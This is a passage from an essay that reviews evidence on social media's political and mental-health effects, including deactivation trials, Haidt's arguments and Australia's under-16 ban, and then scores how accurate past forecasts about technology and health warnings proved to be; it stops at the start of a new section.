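Common opinion of social media turned from hopeful to hostile within about ten years. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, and by 2011 journalists were crediting it with helping to bring down governments. In 2020, 64 percent of Americans told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, while 10 percent said mostly positive. Social media itself also changed in those years. Facebook had no news feed or phone app in 2004, while critics writing after 2016 were mostly judging feeds in which software selects posts to hold people's attention.

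### Hopes for liberation

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, made the best-known hopeful case in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008). He argued that a protest or an encyclopedia used to need an organization with offices and staff to coordinate people. Once coordination became almost free, people could form groups that no organization would have found worth running. Shirky knew some of these groups would be harmful, and gave the example of a forum where girls encouraged one another to starve themselves, but he still thought the new freedom was a gain.

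Malcolm Gladwell disputed this kind of optimism in The New Yorker in October 2010. He pointed to the four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960. They were close friends, and he argued that such friendships lead people to take risks like that. In his view, Facebook and Twitter connect acquaintances, who will do one another small favors but won't go to jail together. He also thought that networks without leaders have trouble agreeing on goals and strategy.

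Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, argued in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that the internet might strengthen dictatorships, because the police could use it to track dissidents, officials could fill it with propaganda, and entertainment could distract everyone else from politics.

Events in Egypt seemed to refute both men almost at once. In June 2010 Wael Ghonim, a marketing manager at Google, anonymously set up a Facebook page about Khaled Said, a young man police had beaten to death in Alexandria. He used the page to call for a protest on January 25, 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on February 11. Ghonim, whom the police had held for eleven days, told CNN that anyone who wanted to liberate a society should just give people the internet. A year later Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who stood to profit from social media as Sarnoff had from television, wrote to investors that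 sharing would make governments more responsive to their citizens.

In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed the country's first freely elected president, and the government that followed jailed many of the protesters. Ghonim took back his claim in a TED talk in December 2015. He said that social media had united Egyptians against Mubarak but later helped to divide them by spreading rumors and rewarding the angriest voices. He still thought that better-designed platforms could help people reason together.

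### What happened to politics

Nobody knows how much Facebook contributed to the Arab uprisings. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) found no studies of political participation from authoritarian countries in Africa or the Middle East that could separate cause from correlation.

Better evidence comes from other places. Research cited in *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the spread of the Russian network VK, and of Facebook worldwide, to show that social media brought more people out to protest. Protesting in Russia is risky, so this counts against Gladwell's claim about close friends. VK also increased hate crimes, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong, much as Nazi radio had the most effect in cities with a history of massacring Jews. The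 increase was largest for attacks by several people. Both results fit Shirky's argument, since easier coordination helps people organize assaults as well as demonstrations.

Gladwell's point about leaderless networks has held up better. Young Egyptians who had organized on Facebook could fill a square, but the Muslim Brotherhood and the army, both hierarchical organizations, fought over the government afterward. Morozov was right that governments would learn to use the platforms. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to distract readers rather than argue with them.

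Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues collected 496 articles on digital media and politics, counting internet access as digital media. For the ten political outcomes studied most, they sorted 354 associations by whether each looked good or bad for democracy. People who used digital media more tended to participate more in politics and, less consistently, to know more about it. They also trusted institutions less, and polarization, hatred and support for populists were mostly higher with greater use. The effects were mostly in the same directions in the 24 articles with causal evidence.

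The good findings came mostly from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad ones mostly from Europe and the United States. That may be a real difference, but researchers have done few studies in authoritarian countries. Sorting findings by direction, as in Suydam's count of calculator studies, doesn't show how large the effects are. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 measurements, and without registration it is easier to leave disappointing results unpublished.

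### Haidt and the teenagers

The argument over social media's effect on politics grew bitter after the American election of 2016, but in the 2020s the loudest argument was about children. According to Braghieri and colleagues, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blamed smartphones and social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argued that childhood had moved onto phones between about 2010 and 2015, leaving children with less sleep, play and time with friends.

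Haidt's book appeared thirteen years after half of American adults had joined social media, and the rise in depression had already happened, so most of his case is an explanation rather than a forecast. He made one testable prediction, that teenagers' mental health would improve substantially within two years if a community kept children off smartphones until high school and off social media until 16, banned phones in schools and gave children more unsupervised play.

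Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book for Nature and wrote that the research didn't support it. Most of the evidence was correlational, and she argued that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

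Haidt and others who shared his view objected that this average combined social media with television and other computer use, and girls with boys. The objection is fair, because a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. Even a small effect on everyone adds up across a country. But sorting the same survey data more finely can't show the direction of cause and effect. To learn that, researchers needed to change who used social media.

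### Leaving Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and the users spent more time socializing with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They continued to use Facebook less after the trial ended.

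Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the researchers, Allcott and Gentzkow, ran a much bigger trial with a larger team, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would feel they were in a study about leaving. Afterward, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

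Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' threshold once they adjusted for having tested 61 outcomes. An average psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations. Young people's emotional state, measured on a somewhat different index, worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022, and the effects of leaving Facebook or Instagram are too small to account for much of that decline. The gain from leaving Facebook seemed to come mostly from people over 35, and the gain from leaving Instagram mostly from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

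Phone data also showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The trial therefore compared using Instagram with using other apps, rather than with spending time off the phone. A separate paper on the same participants found little or no effect on political polarization, which weakens the 2018 result. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

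These trials are hard to apply to Haidt's argument because they enrolled only adults, and because each person quit alone while their friends stayed. Braghieri and colleagues avoided the second problem by studying Facebook's early expansion. Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another, and students joined in large numbers as soon as it reached them. The researchers matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health. They then compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges that hadn't.

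Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that this was about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was largest among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. Students also began to think their classmates drank more than they had previously thought. These findings suggest that many students felt worse because they were comparing themselves with what others posted.

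The study by Braghieri and colleagues is the best evidence that social media harmed a whole community of young people. But the website they studied had no news feed, and its users were college students rather than 13-year-olds. The researchers say their result doesn't show that the overall effect of social media is negative, because they did not measure benefits such as keeping in touch with distant friends.

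### New reviews

No trial comparable in size to Allcott's has taken social media away from young teenagers, so the evidence about them is weaker. One of the better studies surveyed 1,195 pupils in Melbourne every year. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* reports that among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every hundred had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. Measuring use first and symptoms later is better than relying on a single survey, but pupils still chose how long to spend online. This is a weakness because Allcott and colleagues found that the usual methods without random assignment gave misleading answers in their own data, with errors in unpredictable directions.

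The editors of the World Happiness Report (2026) asked two leading critics of social media to lay out their case, then invited papers that would add other perspectives. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) now separate two questions. The first is whether social media is reasonably safe for children, and they present seven kinds of evidence that it isn't, from companies' internal documents to experiments. The second is whether it contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness in many Western countries in the 2010s. They argue that it did, partly because of the scale of the harm they found in answering the first question.

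Geography is the main difficulty for their second answer. Teenagers use social media in similar ways almost everywhere, yet since 2006–2010 young people's well-being has fallen, both absolutely and relative to adults, only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a group. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, the heaviest users were less satisfied with life than light users, by nearly a full point out of ten among girls in Western Europe. But the difference in satisfaction between students with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was about six times larger than the difference between light and heavy users. The report's editors seem about right to conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but not all of it.

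Other reviewers disagree even about the pattern of effects. Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, pooled 59 studies of 547,697 young people and found no significant difference between regions. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of the Effects of Social Media Use*, surveyed earlier reviews because their findings were inconsistent. Reviewers disagree partly because they read different studies. For the World Happiness Report, Przybylski and a colleague compared three prominent expert reports on teenagers and social media and found that less than 1 percent of their sources overlapped.

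Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell want governments to test remedies while researchers are still measuring the harm. They argue that companies change their products faster than scientists can study them, and then cite the missing evidence as a reason not to act, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Why people join what they wish did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a reason that quitting social media alone might be a poor test. They asked more than a thousand American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, under several conditions.

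The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much students would need if the other participating students at their university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether each student would pay to have everyone's accounts deactivated at once, including their own, or would need to be paid to accept it. The researchers told students that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the university, so the answers could have consequences.

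The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform on their own and $39 if others were leaving. They would have paid $24 to have everyone off. Including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average amount people would have paid to $43. Results for Instagram were similar, though the sums were smaller in a 2023 draft, where users wanted $47 to leave on their own and would have paid $10 to have everyone off.

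Students can consistently demand $55 to give up TikTok and offer $24 to abolish it, because staying off it while others use it leaves a student worse off. If a student whose answers match the averages values life on a campus without TikTok at $0, she values using it along with everyone else at −$24 and quitting alone at −$79.

| Situation | Value to her over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
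| Everybody has it, including her | −$24 |
| Everybody has it except her | −$79 |

The last figure, −$79, follows from the other answers. She needs $55 to leave TikTok while others stay, so being the only one without it must be $55 worse for her than having it, and −24 − 55 = −79. Once the others have joined, she is better off joining and losing $24 than staying out and losing $79. Her joining also makes it a little harder for the next student to stay out.

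In general, let J be the value of joining a platform that others use, and S the value of staying off it while others use it. A person joins whenever J is greater than S, and the platform makes her worse off whenever J is below zero, so both happen when S is less than J and J is less than zero. Economists who measure a product's value by what people would need to be paid to give it up assume that S is zero, so they would count this student as $55 better off. This can happen even if she is neither addicted nor mistaken.

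The researchers asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they stayed on it, and the most common answer was fear of missing out. They also asked students the same questions about map apps, where nobody feels excluded by other people's use. The students wanted the apps to exist, so general hostility to technology companies can't explain the results.

The sums are less certain. The sample was college students, the period was four weeks, and the students named their prices without having experienced a mass deactivation. In a survey about Instagram, students put the chance that a mass deactivation would happen at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform, which suggests that doubt was not driving the result. Students on a campus without TikTok would also still have seen friends at other colleges using it, so the platform's true harm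 may be greater.

This weakens one piece of evidence in favor of the farm telephone and radio, that people paid for them and kept them. It also applies to the median of $322 that Americans wanted for a year without social media, since the question was about quitting while others stayed on. Other technologies may have worked the same way, but nobody asked radio listeners in 1935 what they would pay for their whole town to be without radio.

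### Age limits and court cases

If teenagers are in a trap of this kind, a family that keeps its own child off social media faces a disadvantage that a shared rule would remove. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to impose such a rule, by raising the minimum age for holding an account on ten platforms from 13 to 16. The law makes the companies responsible for taking reasonable steps to keep younger children out.

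The first results of Australia's social media ban for under-16s are modest. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March, and the share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The figures come from eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, which is running a two-year study. It blamed the platforms' weak age checks and was investigating five of them. The government has said it will double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars, and it likened the rule to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

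University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 before the country's social media ban for under-16s and three months after it, and published the results in the British Medical Journal. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent of the teenagers said they had used a fake account. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

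Because most children are still on social media, these studies can't show whether the limit improves mental health, and Haidt's prediction hasn't been tested. If the students' answers about TikTok apply to younger teenagers, a child who obeys the limit while her classmates evade it would be in the worst position in the table.

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict was worth $6 million, and a judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict bears on Haidt and Rausch's question about product safety because it concerns how the design of the companies'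 services affected one person. It doesn't show how many other users were harmed or how many benefited.

### Eight verdicts

The evidence runs to 2026, only about fifteen years after half of American adults had joined social media, so the scores are more provisional than those for the older technologies.

Every judgment of whether social media has done more good than harm remains undecided. Leaving Facebook made adults a little happier, its arrival worsened students' mental health, and many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed would rather TikTok didn't exist. But social media has also increased political participation, benefited emerging democracies, and been enjoyable and useful to people nobody has surveyed in the same way. For American teenagers alone, the evidence leans toward harm, but Haidt and Odgers still disagree about how much. Zuckerberg's prediction is undecided because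 lower trust in governments doesn't show whether they have become more responsive. Ghonim's second verdict is undecided because trials have given conflicting results on whether social media polarizes people.

| Verdict | Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirky, 2008 (favorable) | People organize joint action without formal organizations | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
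| Gladwell, 2010 (size claim) | Social media does not bring people into risky protests | No | No | Undecided |
| | Leaderless networks fail to agree on strategy | Yes | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| Morozov, 2011 (hostile) | Authoritarian governments turn the platforms to their own use | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Ghonim, 2011 (favorable) | The internet liberates societies such as Egypt | No | No | Undecided |
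| Zuckerberg, 2012 (favorable) | Governments become more responsive to citizens | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ghonim, 2015 (conditional) | Platforms divide citizens unless their design changes | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Haidt, 2024 (hostile) | Social media leaves many more teenagers mentally ill | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| | Mental health improves within two years where communities adopt his limits | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
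| Odgers, 2024 (size claim) | Social media proves a minor cause of teenage distress | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

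## How often early verdicts proved right

The six scoring sheets contain 42 verdicts and 62 predicted changes. Twenty of those changes happened, 23 did not, and 19 are still undecided. People were therefore right on 47 percent of the 43 predictions that can be settled.

The table breaks the count down by attitude and by kind of claim. Seventeen verdicts were favorable and eleven were hostile. In the other fourteen, the forecaster gave a mixed or conditional verdict, addressed only the size of the effects, or, like White, declined to choose. Seven of the predicted changes are size claims: Woodford's on radio's disappearance, Schramm and colleagues' on television's small effect on most children, Stoll's and Krugman's on the internet's small impact, Dewar's on its wide reach, Gladwell's on risky protests, and Odgers's on teenage distress. The other 55 are component claims. Each favorable or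 hostile verdict also supplies one sign claim, taken from the last column of each sheet.

| Kind of claim | Favorable verdicts (17) | Hostile verdicts (11) | Other verdicts (14) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 9 right, 13 wrong, 4 undecided | 3 right, 6 wrong, 8 undecided | 6 right, 0 wrong, 6 undecided | 18 right, 19 wrong, 18 undecided |
| Size | 1 right | 1 wrong | 1 right, 3 wrong, 1 undecided | 2 right, 4 wrong, 1 undecided |
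| Sign | 6 right, 0 wrong, 11 undecided | 0 right, 2 wrong, 9 undecided | No plain judgment to score | 6 right, 2 wrong, 20 undecided |

Optimists' component claims came true 41 percent of the time (9 of 22) and pessimists' 33 percent (3 of 9). The gap means very little, because rescoring just one of the pessimists' six failed claims as a success would put them ahead, at 44 percent.

The undecided claims matter more because they are unevenly spread. They make up 8 of the 17 hostile component claims but only 4 of the 26 favorable ones. Depending on how the undecided claims turned out, the pessimists' success rate could be from 18 to 65 percent, and the optimists' from 35 to 50 percent. Pessimists tended to predict harms that are hard to measure. Five of their eight undecided claims concern children or teenagers, from Filippo's fear that cheap books would corrupt the young to Haidt's about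 phones.

Four of the optimists' thirteen failed predictions were promises of peace or harmony, made by Marconi, Carty, Harbord and Negroponte. Without those four, half of the favorable component claims that can be judged true or false came true.

The people who gave no plain judgment on balance were right about all six of their component claims that can be settled. This is the most impressive figure in the table, but one reason for it is that Murrow was partly describing programs already on the air in 1958. Of the 20 changes that came, 12 came for the stated reason, and the evidence on seven is unclear. In the remaining case, Jarres was right about the change but clearly wrong about the reason.

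These percentages don't measure how well people in general foresee a technology's effects, because the verdicts aren't a random sample. Even if the 43 settled claims were a random sample, one that small would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 61 percent.

### If one doubtful case went the other way

Among the eight scored predictions of whether a technology would do more good than harm, all six optimistic ones were right and both pessimistic ones were wrong. But they covered only three technologies, radio in the United States, calculators and the internet, and all three were scored as net goods, so any optimist about them was bound to be right and any pessimist wrong. Three of the six optimists, Kaempffert, Harbord and Barlow, got none of their predicted changes right.

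Television is the most doubtful case, since its benefits and harms are both large and every judgment on it is scored as undecided. If television were found to have done more good than harm, Sarnoff and the British optimists would be right, and Van Horne and the British critics would be wrong. Marsh's judgment would still be scored as undecided, because he never said whether the good outweighed the harm. The optimists would then have eight right and none wrong, and the pessimists none right and four wrong.

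If the scorer decided that television had done more harm than good, the optimists would have been right six times out of eight and the pessimists two out of four. The pessimists' success rate would rise from zero to 50 percent because of one judgment on which reasonable people disagree.

Rescoring the internet as a net harm would make Negroponte, Barlow and Dewar wrong and leave the optimists with three right and three wrong. The pessimists' score would not change, because the internet sheet contains no hostile verdict. So the optimists' perfect score depends on how the internet is scored and on who is in the sample.

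Single component claims have much less influence. Changing one answer moves the overall success rate by only about two percentage points.

### What six cases can prove

People often conclude more broadly from this history that fears of disaster can be dismissed because they have never come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reviews predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilization, and notes that none has done so.

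None of the six technologies destroyed the societies that adopted them either. How much does that prove? Medical researchers have the same problem when they give a new drug to a few patients and nobody suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the standard calculation. Let p be the true rate of the bad outcome, and suppose that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no bad outcome in n cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at the 95 percent level is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

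(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 39 percent of major new technologies ended in disaster, there would still be no disaster among six of them about one time in twenty.

The 39 percent is an upper limit, and the actual rate could be much lower. A rate of zero fits the record better. The six cases are also consistent with one major technology in ten ending in disaster, because at that rate six in a row would avoid disaster more than half the time. It would take 29 technologies without a disaster to push the upper limit below 10 percent, and 299 to push it below 1 percent.

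Palladium's own list is shorter, with four earlier threats besides AI, which gives an upper limit of 53 percent. At least two of the four, nuclear war and global warming, are still threats.

The upper limit also depends on what counts as a disaster. Radio strengthened the Nazis in 1933 and helped spread the killing in Rwanda. Counting it as one disaster in six would raise the limit to 58 percent. The calculation also assumes that the six are a random draw from all major technologies, which they aren't, since people remember them partly because societies went on using them.

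The scoring sheets also contain almost no predictions that civilization would collapse, so there is little to test. None of the eleven hostile verdicts included one. The only people who expected the world to end were Luther's followers, who welcomed the prospect.

### Larger counts of forecasts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared many predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

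Wise also found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that knowledge of the particular field was not related to it at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were proved about as accurate as predictions of change. In the scoring sheets, by contrast, only one of the five settled claims that a technology would matter little proved right, but five claims are too few to weigh against Wise's much larger sample.

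The blogger Luu disagrees about expertise. He graded well-known futurists, found that nearly all had poor records, and concluded that the more accurate forecasters he knew of had deep knowledge of their subject. But he chose the accurate forecasters from memory because he already thought they had done well, which he says may have biased the comparison. Wise's result deserves more weight because his sample was not picked for success.

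In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a famous list of a hundred inventions they thought very likely by 2000. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay". About 45 percent passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

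Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser points out that they can't have meant only that most of the inventions were plausible, because they also made a second list of "less likely" inventions. They described those as bets at even money, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability of up to 83 percent. They must therefore have thought the inventions on the main list were more than 83 percent likely.

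How many forecasts are counted as correct also depends on who judges them. Albright's panelists differed widely among themselves, and Krugman counted only about a third of the same hundred forecasts as correct. The gap was far larger for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 percent accuracy, while Luu, who went through the list Diamandis had cited, put it at 7 percent.

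Some forecasters have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts about the year 2020, as judged by experts. Accuracy differed significantly between technologies that handle information and those that act physically on a target. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, as Albright had. Five of the six technologies in the scoring sheets carry or store information. Their inventors may therefore have found it unusually easy to predict what the machines would be able to do, but the sheets are about the machines' effects on society.

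Social and economic forecasts come closer to predicting whether a technology will do more good than harm. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) assessed 761 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents on subjects such as population, energy and the economy. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Forecasts of every length beat uninformed guesses, and those for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts.

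Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by its standard for an uninformed guess. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that old forecasts teach disappointingly little. Most forecasters didn't say how confident they were, and nobody knows how well a simple poll or a continued trend line would have done on the same questions, so a forecaster could have scored well just by predicting easy things.

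That criticism applies fully to the 47 percent in the scoring sheets. The figure is close to Wise's and Albright's, but that may be a coincidence. Predicting that television would become a main source of news was much easier than predicting that radio would end war, and no one has measured the difference in difficulty.

In the scoring sheets, 69 percent of the predicted changes can be settled. The proportion left undecided is less surprising given that Mullins's team could verify only 57 percent of the 761 forecasts it had chosen for being specific enough to check.

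### False alarms over health and the environment

Wise and Albright graded hopeful and neutral forecasts along with fearful ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European Environment Agency report, covers only warnings. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a suspected harm before they have proof. Critics say it leads to rules against imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as such a mistake, mostly from four books and reviews.

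They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the danger had never existed. Their list breaks down as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
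| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a corn disease that the US Department of Agriculture expected to return in 1971, and swine flu. In 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, so President Gerald Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the program caused some deaths.

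Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They found four in 88 cases, but that makes false alarms look rarer than they are, because a third of the cases are undecided. Of the 32 cases they scored plainly as either a real risk or a false alarm, four, or one in eight, were false alarms.

Their first condition also keeps the number of false alarms low. A small 1998 study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism, but much larger studies found no link. Because no government had restricted the vaccine, the case went into the third category. That makes sense for a study of regulation, but a person who warned about the vaccine was still wrong. If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms in 43, or about one in three.

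Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but thought the criteria let very uncertain dangers pass as real. He was criticizing the original version of the study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He wrote that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, it took an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger was real. Criteria like these can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the study found so few false alarms.

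Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that the number of true false alarms is small. If Cox is right about half of the 28 real risks, those cases are moved to the undecided group, and all eleven unregulated alarms were false, then 15 of 29 settled alarms would be false, or about half. Even then, the health warnings would have done better than the hostile component claims in the scoring sheets, two-thirds of which failed. A fair sample of warnings would probably do better than this, because the 88 cases came from people who were looking for false alarms.

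There are good reasons not to expect the same record from predictions about social effects. A warning about a chemical usually concerns one harm, such as cancer, that everybody agrees is bad. Scientists can feed the chemical to rats at several doses and compare them with rats that got none. They have normally done laboratory tests before a regulator hears the warning, whereas Filippo could write his without testing anything. Even with these advantages, scientists took years to work out that the way saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats doesn't seem to apply to people.

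A chemical warning is also closer to a claim about one effect than to a claim about whether a technology does more good than harm. Hansen and Tickner mostly asked whether a danger was real, and rarely had to weigh it against everything else the substance did. They came closest with cases like nitrites, which can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism. American regulators lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the carcinogens. Nobody has found a comparable way to keep television's benefits for vocabulary while removing its effect on voter turnout.

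### Were the doomers right?

The blogger algon33 defends the pessimists differently in *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), a reply to people who dismiss fears about AI by pointing to old fears about coffee and television. According to algon33, the old alarmists mostly predicted the changes correctly. Coffee shops did become breeding grounds for revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and television and the internet did ruin people's ability to read complex works. But the alarmists misjudged the overall effect, algon33 argues, because they missed benefits that made the changes worthwhile.

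The table gives little support to the first half of this argument. Only three of the nine hostile component claims that can be settled came true: Perotti's that texts would be faulty, Filippo's that ordinary people would leave orthodox belief, and Morozov's that authoritarian governments would use social media. The pessimists about television did worst, with four failures and no successes. One of those failures was Van Horne's claim that literacy would fall, though algon33 might answer that reading difficult books is a separate question, and the sheets have no evidence on that.

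The essay's examples do better partly because its author chose them and decided how to restate them. "Coffee shops will destroy the social order" is right if it means that rebels will meet in them, but not if it means that society will fall apart. algon33 concedes that the alarmists tended to make the more extreme kind of claim. Still, if all eight undecided hostile claims came true, the pessimists would have been right about 11 of 17 changes, and the essay would describe them fairly.

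The second half of algon33's claim, that the alarmists misjudged the balance, fits the two predictions of net harm that can be settled, Woodford's about radio and the parents' about calculators. But neither is an example of what algon33 describes, because Woodford and the parents were each also wrong about the only change they predicted that can be settled.

Filippo is the best example of the type, since he foresaw that people would leave the Church's teaching. But algon33 notes that we judge whether a change was worthwhile by the values of those who came after it, and that people in the past would have seen much of our world as a ruin. By his own values, Filippo was right that printing would do more harm than good.

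## Which arguments predicted well

Bussi and Filippo de Strata both expected printing to make books cheap, reasoned from that, and were right about a change that followed from it. Bussi welcomed cheap books and Filippo dreaded them, so counting hopeful and hostile verdicts puts them on opposite sides. Sorting the predictions by the argument behind them groups the two together, and can show which kinds of reasoning worked.

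Of the 62 predicted changes in the scoring sheets, 49 rest mainly on one of seven common arguments. The other 13 fit none of the seven. They include the Lutherans' expectation of the last days and Stoll's view that the internet would change little because it worked badly in 1995. When a forecaster used several arguments, the prediction counts under the one it depended on most. Another person might sort a few predictions differently.

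### What becomes cheap will be done more

Some people made predictions by assuming that a technology would lower the cost of something, that many people already wanted more of it, and that nobody would be able to stop them from getting it. Seven of these eight predictions came true. Bussi expected people of modest means to buy books. Filippo and Berthold expected ordinary people to leave the Church's teaching once they could read scripture in their own language, and Luther's followers expected his doctrine to spread. Perotti saw that a press could copy a mistake as cheaply as a good text. Negroponte expected ordinary people to gain access to a worldwide store of information, and Shirky expected groups to form once it cost almost nothing to organize them.

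The one failure was Kaempffert's prediction of a radio university. Radio made lectures almost free to hear, but most listeners preferred music and comedy. Price had not been the main thing keeping them away from lectures.

Albright drew a similar lesson from the forecasts of 1967. He advised forecasters to look for lasting trends in which falling costs let more people experiment, because what they learn lowers costs further.

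A forecaster can be right about a technology's price and still be wrong about how people will use it. Patrick Dixon, one of the futurists Luu graded, was roughly right about how much cheaper phone lines would become, but he wrongly concluded that households would install many of them. He also thought calls would become so cheap that phone companies would stop tracking them individually, even though he expected the cost of storing data to fall steeply too, which would make tracking cheaper.

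### Time spent on the new thing comes from something else

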